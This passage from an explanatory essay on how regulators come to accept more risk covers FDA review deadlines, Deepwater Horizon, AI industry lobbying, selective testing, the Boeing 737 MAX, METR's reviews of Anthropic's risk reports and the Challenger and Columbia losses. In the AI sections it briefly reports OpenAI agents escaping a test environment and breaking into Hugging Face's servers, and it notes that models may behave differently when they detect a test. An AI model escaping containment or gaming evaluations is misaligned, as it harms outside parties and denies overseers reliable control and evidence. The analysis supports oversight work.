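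The FDA disputed that study. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reports that the agency's own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before the deadline, but not enough to rule out chance. Its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. The researchers rechecked their statistics and stood by them. The FDA's answer is weaker than it sounds because withdrawals are rare. Suppose the FDA normally withdraws 3% of drugs and approves 100 just before their deadlines. If haste doubled withdrawals from three to six, the difference would not be statistically significant by the usual convention, because chance alone would produce six or more about 8% of the time. Warnings and safety alerts are more common, so they are a better test.

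The deadlines also had benefits. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, KFF Health News reports, and some patients lived because a good drug reached them sooner. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that this could outweigh the harm. Patients' groups had wanted faster reviews as much as the companies had, and Congress voted for them openly, so the fee programme does not meet the test for capture. It does look like mild erosion, because Congress chose speed but nobody openly chose to accept more dangerous drugs in return. The penalties also favour speed, since a missed deadline is obvious at once while a bad approval may take years to discover.

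### The Minerals Management Service

On 20 April 2010 an oil well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil escaped into the sea for 87 days. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, was responsible for the safety of offshore drilling. It also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of their income, so any safety rule that slowed drilling also delayed payments that were one of the largest sources of federal revenue apart from taxes.

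The agency's staff had grown close to the industry. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that about a third of the staff at a royalty office in Denver had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that some had used drugs and had sex with company employees. A month after the blowout, the acting inspector general, Mary Kendall, reported that inspectors at a district office in Louisiana had accepted hunting trips and tickets to sporting events. One had carried out four inspections of a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. The MMS had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf.

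Carpenter and Moss quote a *Wall Street Journal* columnist who called the agency a rubber stamp for BP and its failure a striking example of capture. The scandals are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The Denver office sold oil and gas and had no part in safety, and the district office that approved BP's plans for the well was not the one involved in the scandal.

The history of the rules is better evidence. Oil companies had moved into much deeper water since the 1990s, where wells are under higher pressure and harder to reach when something fails, but the MMS had changed its requirements little. Shortly before the blowout, the rig's crew misread a pressure test meant to show whether the well was sealed. MMS rules neither required that test nor explained how to judge it. The agency had also spent years encouraging companies to adopt formal safety management systems, and in 2009 it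 proposed making parts of them compulsory. BP replied that the voluntary programmes were working and that it did not support such extensive rules. The proposal was still pending when the well blew out, and a broader version became law in October 2010.

This is policy drift, and it meets most of Carpenter and Moss's test. The public had an interest in rules suited to deep water, the agency left the old ones in place, and companies deliberately resisted new ones. But the companies' resistance may not have been the main cause. Christopher Carrigan, in a chapter of the book that Carpenter and Moss edited, argues that the MMS largely did what elected politicians wanted. Presidents and Congresses of both parties had pressed for more offshore oil and the revenue from it, and so had much of the public. An agency with the same instructions and budget might have neglected safety even if no inspector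 had accepted a ticket. After the spill, the Interior Department abolished the MMS and gave leasing, safety and revenue to separate offices.

### Influence over the rules for AI

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three features that make an industry prone to regulatory capture: rapid innovation, concentrated resources, and companies that know more than their regulators. AI has all three. But few governments license AI models, so researchers have mostly studied influence over rules that do not exist yet.

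For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy and recorded which channels of influence each described.

| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence over researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
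| Information management: control over what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The counts show how many experts thought of each channel of influence, but they don't measure how powerful it is. The experts worried mainly that the United States would end up with no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals too heavily. The prominence of agenda-setting makes sense in a young field, where a company that persuades officials to measure danger a particular way may never need to fight over the standard itself.

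In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of industry influence, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerated claims about technology, and searched 100 news articles for them. They had collected 25 of the articles themselves and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around major AI summits and the negotiation of the EU's AI Act. They found 249 instances. Attempts to shape public debate were the most common, followed by breaches and contentious readings of existing laws. The most frequent argument was that regulation stifles innovation.

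These numbers depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from their own collection but only 3% of those from Reuters. The low Reuters figure does not mean lobbying is rare, because companies lobby every day and a news agency reports what is new. Private meetings appear only when somebody reveals them. The coding also took a good deal of judgement. Two people read each article, and in 35 of the 100 cases they had identified no mechanism in common before they discussed it.

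News coverage can show which tactics companies use and how they justify them in public, but not how often companies use these tactics or whether they work. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture or its causes. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency goes further than their count supports. One case they cite, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. Companies took part in drafting the code, and critics say each draft was weaker than the last until the protections for human rights became optional. To prove capture, someone would still have to connect those changes to what the companies asked for.

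Spending records are a firmer guide to how hard companies try to influence policy, but they don't measure whether the companies succeed. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Elections attract much larger sums. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are among the backers of a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns. Birhane and colleagues report that it has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The companies therefore do not all want the same rules, which makes it harder for any one of them to capture a regulator alone.

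Anthropic has also drafted an AI bill, which it had been circulating confidentially in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, the outside evaluators who test models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

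The provision on blocking models matters most for an approval standard because it would put the burden of proof on the government, whereas a licensing regime puts it on the developer. Inconclusive evidence would then favour release, which would suit a developer with models to sell. But companies often draft bills, Congress had not adopted this one, and a company might sincerely prefer a modest law because a strict one couldn't pass. The episode shows an attempt to influence the rules, but it would be evidence of capture only if Congress weakened its own bill as a result.

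### When companies want a higher bar

Stigler expected established companies to want strict rules, at least for newcomers. He proposed that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry, and noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives Sam Peltzman's view that even useful safety rules can limit entry, because large drug companies can bear the cost of the FDA's requirements far more easily than small ones. Some critics of AI licensing similarly argue that leading developers who call for it may be hoping to shut out start-ups.

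Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture and contrast it with corrosive capture, in which companies weaken the rules or their enforcement. Which kind to expect depends on who bears the cost of a requirement. Suppose approval costs $50 million per model. A developer with $10 billion in sales would spend half a percent of that on one approval, while a start-up with $50 million in sales would spend all of it. The large developer gains if the rule keeps it from losing more than $50 million in business to start-ups. But a six-month delay can cost the large developer more than anyone else, because it loses sales of a model that is ready to launch.

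Companies that already run expensive tests therefore have reason to support a law that makes those tests compulsory and to oppose an examiner with the power to delay or refuse their next model. They can get both if a licence is expensive to obtain but the regulator requires little evidence of safety. Start-ups will then stay out, while dangerous models from established developers are approved. A high barrier to entry can also have no effect on safety. The Civil Aeronautics Board protected existing airlines from new competitors for four decades, but for the last two a separate agency decided whether their aircraft were safe to fly.

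## What happens when the applicant knows more than the examiner?

An examiner whom nobody has lobbied or offered a job can still approve a dangerous product, because the evidence comes from the company that wants to sell it. The company has seen every failure in the laboratory, while the examiner sees an application and can't easily find out the rest. Economists call this gap an information asymmetry. If it widens, or applicants get better at exploiting it, the examiner accepts more risk without noticing.

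### How applicants can select the evidence

The applicant usually designs the tests and knows best where the product is weak. Without falsifying any data, it can choose conditions in which the weakness won't appear, select which results to report, and keep testing until the results are good enough, then stop.

Suppose an unsafe product passes a test 5% of the time by luck. If the applicant may run five independent tests and report only the best result, the product has a 0.95⁵, or about 77%, chance of failing all five, so it is approved about 23% of the time. The last column of the table is calculated assuming that half of all products are unsafe and that a safe product passes each test 90% of the time.

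| Tests the applicant may run before reporting the best | Chance that an unsafe product passes | Unsafe share of the products that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 18% |
| 10 | 40% | 29% |
| 20 | 64% | 39% |

The written rule requires one passed test in every row. Cheaper testing can therefore weaken a standard that allows selective reporting, and a software test costs far less to repeat than a crash test or a clinical trial. Repeating tests helps the applicant less if the tests share a flaw, because they then tend to pass or fail together.

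Choosing when to stop collecting data has a similar effect. A common statistical test gives a false positive 5% of the time. If researchers check their data at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first positive result, the rate rises to about 14%.

An examiner can defeat selective reporting by learning of every test before it starts. The FDA comes close to this because companies must send it their plans before they test a new drug on people. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the agency's files on 12 antidepressants with the medical journals. The FDA knew of 74 trials and judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94% of the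 trials had succeeded, while the examiners knew that the figure was 51%.

### When the applicant decides to stop

Even an applicant that reports everything has an advantage if it controls when the research ends. The economists Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani treat approval as a form of persuasion in *Research and the Approval Process* (2019). In their model, the applicant pays for the research, both sides learn from each result as it arrives, and the examiner decides whether to approve.

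Suppose half of all products are safe, and the examiner is willing to approve any product with at least a 90% chance of being safe. If testing costs almost nothing, the applicant does best to keep testing until the estimated chance of safety reaches 90% and then stop. Every approved product is then barely acceptable, and one in ten is unsafe. If the examiner could hold out for 95%, only one in twenty would be unsafe. The applicant's chance of approval would fall only from 56% to 53%, because an estimate that starts at 50% has a 0.5/q chance of ever reaching a bar q.

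An examiner who has announced a bar of 95% will be tempted to give way when an applicant refuses to go beyond 90%, because rejecting the application would mean losing a product that the examiner thinks is worth having. Applicants who expect this will stop at 90%, and the announced bar will have no effect. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, an examiner who can commit in advance sets a higher bar and gets more research. But when research is expensive enough in the model, society does better if the applicant decides when to stop, because an examiner who pays none of the costs asks for too much.

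The political scientist Nolan McCarty explains why the gap is hard to close in a chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, edited by Carpenter and Moss. The more complex an industry is, the harder it is for an agency to learn about it independently, and most people with the necessary knowledge work in the industry or expect to. Agencies therefore depend more on companies' expertise as complexity grows. McCarty's main example is finance, but the argument applies to any technology that outsiders struggle to understand.

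### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had approved the design in March 2017.

In both accidents a faulty sensor set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. Boeing added it because the MAX's engines, which were larger than the previous 737's and mounted in a different position, made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but the software relied on only one of them. On the Lion Air flight, it pushed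 the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots tried to raise it.

The most detailed account of the approval is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which they received about 600,000 pages of records.

Much of the examination took place inside Boeing. The FAA lets approved companies do some of its work, a practice known as delegation. It used to appoint individual engineers, but now it authorises a company, which chooses and manages the staff. At Boeing, these employees were called authorized representatives. They checked on the FAA's behalf that designs met FAA requirements, while Boeing continued to pay them.

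In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the 737's existing speed trim system. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might bring a "greater certification and training impact". One of the authorized representatives agreed with the plan, and the committee found no evidence that this person told the FAA. Presenting MCAS as an addition to a familiar system made close examination less likely.

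Boeing also had evidence of the danger from a simulator test in 2012. One of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the situation "catastrophic". The assumed response time in federal guidelines is four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew of the result, but no rule required them to tell the FAA, and the committee found no evidence that any of them did.

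In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail's stabilizer further at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. FAA officials agreed without knowing about the redesign, which they learned of only after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

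Some of Boeing's own examiners saw the problem. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, an authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, both of which contributed to the crashes, but did not tell the FAA. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the authorized representatives who replied perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, which may help explain such silence.

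The FAA's specialists also faced pressure from their own managers. The committee found that managers had overruled them and sided with Boeing, including in a dispute over lightning protection on Boeing's 787. In a draft internal survey from February 2020, 43% of the FAA safety staff who replied thought the agency delegated too much to industry, though the survey took place after the crashes, which may have influenced the answers. Because the 787 dispute had nothing to do with MCAS, the overruling is better evidence about the FAA's general habits than about why it approved the MAX.

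It isn't clear how much of the blame belongs to delegation. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. A company can also deceive an agency that delegates nothing, but delegation made the omissions easier because the people with the FAA's authority to object depended on Boeing for their careers.

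Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the approval complied with the regulations. If so, the case fits the definition of erosion even more closely. The written criterion stayed the same, but the FAA accepted a much greater risk than it realised because it lacked evidence that Boeing possessed.

### Who may certify each new aircraft

The FAA issues a type certificate to approve a design, and an airworthiness certificate to confirm that each finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate. MCAS was part of the design, so an inspector who compared each finished MAX with the approved plans would have found nothing wrong with MCAS.

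The FAA nevertheless stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX after the crashes, and it withdrew the same power for the 787 in 2022 over poor production quality. In April 2025 Maria Cantwell (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the FAA about an earlier attempt to return this power to Boeing. FAA officials had asked their superiors to restore it in August 2023, saying that the quality of Boeing's aircraft was steadily improving. The inspector general of the Department of Transportation later found that the FAA's own data showed quality declining. A panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX mid-flight in January 2024, before senior officials could approve the request.

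The inspector general recommended that the FAA set specific, measurable criteria for Boeing to meet before it regained the power to issue certificates. The FAA agreed to do so by 30 September 2025. On 29 September, Boeing and the FAA began issuing certificates on alternating weeks. The FAA (2025) argued that this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, where they could find faults earlier.

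In July 2026 the FAA (2026) restored Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing and the FAA had issued them in alternate weeks for eight months, and the FAA based its decision on comparable findings about production quality in both sets of weeks. This was a sensible way to test Boeing, because both sets of inspectors dealt with the same factories during the same months. The results are much better evidence than the claim of steady improvement in 2023.

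Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was watching during the comparison, and they may be less strict once it is over. A difference in rare faults is also hard to detect this way. Suppose each side certified 200 aircraft, and the FAA missed serious faults in 1% of its aircraft while Boeing missed them in 2%. That would be only two aircraft for the FAA and four for Boeing on average, and there would be about a 27% chance that Boeing's weeks looked no worse than the FAA's. Neither of the FAA's announcements gives the number of faults or the score that Boeing had to reach, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the test was.

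On this record, the 2026 restoration looks more like earned trust than erosion. The FAA made the decision openly, had new evidence, and continues to inspect Boeing's production. If it had returned the power in 2023, against the evidence of its own data, that would have been erosion. The case for trust would be stronger if the FAA published its criteria and the quality data, and said what results would lead it to withdraw the power again.

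The restored power does not cover approving designs, and Congress separately restricted the delegation of that work after the crashes. Under a 2020 law, the FAA must verify a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond before it delegates certification tasks for safety-critical design features. The law applies to assumptions such as a four-second response from startled pilots.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk claims

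AI developers decide what safety evidence to show outsiders, except where laws require disclosure. Anthropic publishes risk reports under its safety framework and has invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to review parts of those reports. METR can't refuse a licence, but its reviews show how far a company's public account can differ from what the company's records support.

In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests.

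Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, covered misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were less reassured by the safeguards and the training, and they called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

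METR had better access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), from 12 August to 29 October METR received test scores for unreleased models and internal training measurements, and it interviewed researchers. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to help from AI. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

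The same access let METR compare the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. "Less than two" is accurate for 1.97, but it would lead a reader to picture a smaller number.

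METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. METR also thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's framework. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models.

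These reviews do not show Anthropic hiding a danger it knew about, and the company let METR publish criticism of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also raised its own rating of the misalignment risk in August because of uncertainty after recent incidents. A company that only wanted to look safe would have had little reason to raise it. But outsiders cannot check METR's conclusions against the redacted evidence. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, but a company hiding bad results could give the same reason. METR reduced the problem by keeping the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

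Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence and staff to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees, but its published disagreements suggest that these ties have not made it simply compliant. Its lack of authority is a more serious weakness, because a company that dislikes a review can refuse the next one.

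Even an examiner with full access could misjudge a model, because the model may behave differently when it detects a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges this limitation.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to explain what the records leave out. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, which published a detailed report on its investigation in late August.

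On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. They denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). OpenAI publicly defended its decision the next day.

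ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him it fired him over how he did so. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

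An outsider can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company has good reasons to restrict what its employees share, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. The researchers also wrote that the way OpenAI communicated about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. That could be true even if OpenAI's account is correct, because colleagues who don't know what they are allowed to share may stop talking to outsiders. If they do, METR will learn less from its next investigation, however much access the company formally grants.

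### Is delegation unavoidable?

Defenders of delegation argue that examiners can never match the industry's expertise. A manufacturer employs thousands of engineers who have worked on one aircraft for years. If the FAA tried to repeat all their work, it would need about as many engineers, and approval would take far longer. AI examiners face the same problem, because the leading developers pay very high salaries and only their own staff can study the newest models.

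This is a good argument for some delegation, but it doesn't explain the failure over MCAS. Comparing 10 seconds with four doesn't require a Boeing engineer's knowledge. An FAA pilot could have run the same simulator test if the agency had known that MCAS was important, and a rule requiring Boeing to disclose that would have been a small burden. At times the agency's own specialists had the expertise it needed, but its managers overruled them.

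An examiner can check an applicant's work without being able to do all of it. Suppose the FAA rechecks a random tenth of the findings that Boeing's staff make on its behalf. If Boeing had hidden faults in 20 findings, the FAA would have an 88% chance of rechecking at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁰). If it had hidden only one, the chance would be 10%. Random checks therefore suit routine work, such as comparing finished aircraft with their plans, where carelessness tends to cause many faults. A single new function that could bring down an aircraft needs a dedicated examiner who does not work for the applicant. To assign one, the agency has to know that the function is new, and in June 2013 Boeing's employees decided not to emphasise that.

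## How does each accepted risk become the baseline for the next?

An examiner who has all the evidence and no reason to favour the applicant can still lower the standard by comparing each new warning sign with the last one accepted instead of with the original requirement. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept departures from its own standard because nothing bad has followed. She found it in the records of NASA, which ran the space shuttle and also judged whether each flight was safe.

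### Vaughan's study of the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven crew members. Two solid-fuel boosters, each made of stacked steel segments, helped lift the shuttle. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed every joint, the second as a backup for the first. In the cold that morning the seal in one joint failed, and hot gas burned through the booster. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching in such cold. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA.

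In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan says she expected a typical case of misconduct. She had chosen three apparent rule violations to study in depth. Thirteen months in, she discovered that all three had complied with NASA's rules and threw out her hypothesis, as she recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (2004).

Vaughan found in the archives that NASA repeated the same five steps flight after flight. Engineers inspecting the recovered boosters found damage that the design did not allow for. NASA officially acknowledged it as a possible danger. Engineers reviewed the evidence, NASA formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. When it came back safely, the accepted damage became part of the experience against which engineers judged the next damage. The design still called for no damage to the O-rings, but after the first acceptance reviewers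 asked whether new damage resembled the old. Vaughan argues in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997) that the first decision therefore mattered most, and one manager told her it was like losing your virginity, because "you can't go back."

### The O-ring record

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which investigated the disaster in 1986, reconstructed the history of the joints.

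| Flight | What engineers found | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First erosion in flight: 0.053 inches of a main ring | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion of main rings in two joints | Accepted further erosion, up to a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches |
| January 1985 | Soot beyond the main rings and the first heat damage to a backup ring, after the coldest launch so far | Judged the risk acceptable |
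| April 1985 | A main ring that never sealed and lost 0.171 inches; 0.032 inches gone from its backup | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |

The criterion for acceptable damage loosened, even though the damage did not simply get deeper with each flight. The erosion of 1981 remained the worst on any main ring between booster segments, and the 0.171 inches came from a different joint, at the nozzle. Thiokol had originally expected that hot gas would never touch the rings. In 1984 it calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and it cited a laboratory test in which a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed, thereby replacing a requirement of no damage with a margin of about 5%.

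A year later the nozzle ring eroded nearly twice as much as the supposed maximum. NASA blamed a leak test done at too low a pressure, raised the pressure and kept flying. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked the NASA manager in charge of the boosters why he still trusted the same kind of analysis for the other joints. He answered that the higher-pressure test guaranteed that the ring could seal.

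That test was itself causing damage. Technicians checked each joint by forcing air between the rings, which could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. In the first nine flights, at lower test pressures, engineers found only one damaged ring in the joints between segments. After NASA raised the test pressure in those joints to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half the flights had such damage. NASA and Thiokol knew of the connection and accepted the damage to be sure that the rings were in place. According to Vaughan, frequent erosion then reassured the engineers because they had predicted it.

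Reviewers also relied on the backup ring, citing it as a reason to fly even after NASA formally stopped treating it as dependable in December 1982. NASA made that change because tests showed that the metal parts of the joint bent apart under pressure.

Warnings lost detail as they moved up the hierarchy. After the cold launch of January 1985, an 18-page briefing listed low temperature as a concern, but the version presented at the top-level review was a single chart that did not mention temperature. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, told the commission he did it because he was asked to.

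### Gambling or following the rules

The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, in which each survival encourages another pull of the trigger. Vaughan rejects the comparison because a player of Russian roulette knows that the gun is loaded. At NASA, a waiver was a signed exception granted after an extra review, though the commission took waivers to mean that managers were ignoring constraints. "Acceptable risk" appeared in the paperwork for parts throughout the shuttle. The Thiokol engineers who opposed the last launch had recommended the earlier ones.

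Vaughan's account explains the official decisions well, but it explains less well what some engineers wrote privately. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his managers of a catastrophe. Vaughan points out that "catastrophe" was a formal category, which NASA applied to more than 700 parts. But Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which was not a formal term. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling opened a progress report with the word "HELP!"

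Some people did see the danger, but they lacked the numbers that NASA required in its reviews from anyone who wanted to stop. Each safe return added to the numbers in favour of continuing. The burden of proof had moved from those who wanted to fly to those who wanted to wait. The NIH had moved the burden in its recombinant DNA rules publicly, after hearings, but nobody at NASA had decided to move it.

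### What 24 safe flights prove

The Challenger disaster happened on the shuttle's 25th flight, after 24 safe ones. If every flight has the same independent chance p of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights is (1 − p)²⁴. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest risk compatible with that record at 95% confidence, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 12%. Even with a one-in-nine chance of disaster on each flight, a shuttle would have a 6% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely.

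Experience without accidents is some evidence of safety. Suppose an analyst begins by thinking that a risk of 1 in 10 per flight and a risk of 1 in 100 are equally likely. A record of 24 safe flights has an 8% chance of occurring under the first and a 79% chance under the second, so it makes the lower risk about ten times as likely as the higher one. But the same record is little help in distinguishing 1 in 100 from 1 in 100,000, because both make 24 safe flights likely. That second distinction mattered for the space shuttle, because Feynman reported that NASA's managers put the risk near 1 in 100,000 while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights by the time the program ended in 2011.

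The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. The coldest of the 24 flights had O-rings at 53°F, and Challenger's were at about 31°F. On the eve of the launch, managers looked only at the temperatures of the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. The commission counted damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. Thiokol also had results from laboratory tests, reported in 1985, in which an O-ring at 75°F lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds and one at 50°F had not regained it after ten minutes.

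### Foam strikes and the loss of Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint, but it was already accepting another kind of damage in the same way. The tiles that protected the shuttle from the heat of re-entry were fragile, so the design rules required that no debris come off the critical zone of the foam-insulated external fuel tank. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many tiles that NASA had to replace more than 300. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces how NASA came to treat such damage as a routine maintenance issue.

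The largest pieces came from a foam ramp near the front of the tank. One piece, 19 by 12 inches, broke off in June 1983, and NASA repaired the tiles and closed the matter without correcting the cause. After another large loss in 1992, one NASA office classed the damage as an accepted risk, while another said it was not a safety issue. In October 2002 a piece of the ramp dented part of a booster. NASA had formally classed every earlier ramp loss it noticed as an anomaly, which it had to resolve or explain before the next launch. This time managers assigned a lesser "action", with a deadline that slipped until after the next two flights.

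Columbia made the second of those flights. Foam from the ramp struck its left wing during launch on 16 January 2003. Managers declined to request pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, and on 1 February it broke apart during re-entry, killing its crew of seven.

At the review in October 2002, the manager of the tank project had argued that foam had not dangerously damaged the shuttle in 112 flights. That was the wrong number to use because the ramp had probably stayed intact on most of those flights, so they provided no evidence about what a large piece would do to a wing. NASA knew of three earlier flights on which the ramp had shed foam, and the same formula gives an upper limit of 63% for the chance that such a loss destroys the shuttle. Counting all six earlier losses that investigators eventually found lowers the limit only to 39%. The actual risk may have been much lower,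 but NASA's experience had not ruled out a risk that high.

NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% chance that the ramp would not shed foam again. It had left out three known losses and ignored the flights without usable images. The board found seven losses on the 72 flights with usable images, or about one in ten.

The board describes the experience base at NASA as "an elastic waistband" that stretched to hold ever larger departures from the design. Its chapter comparing the two accidents agrees closely with Vaughan, but this is not independent support, because she worked on the board's staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), largely wrote that chapter. The dates and classifications are stronger evidence because they come from NASA's own documents. Booster engineers had left a trail of increasingly worried memos before the first accident, but the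 board found no similar trail about foam before the second.

### Experiments on near misses

Laboratory studies suggest why a lucky escape can make people bolder. In experiments published in 2008, the business-school professors Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people, some of them from NASA, to judge the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed.

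In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dangerous storm. Everyone received the same odds of damage. Those who also learned that earlier drives in such weather had ended safely were more willing to go. They accepted the odds but worried less about them.

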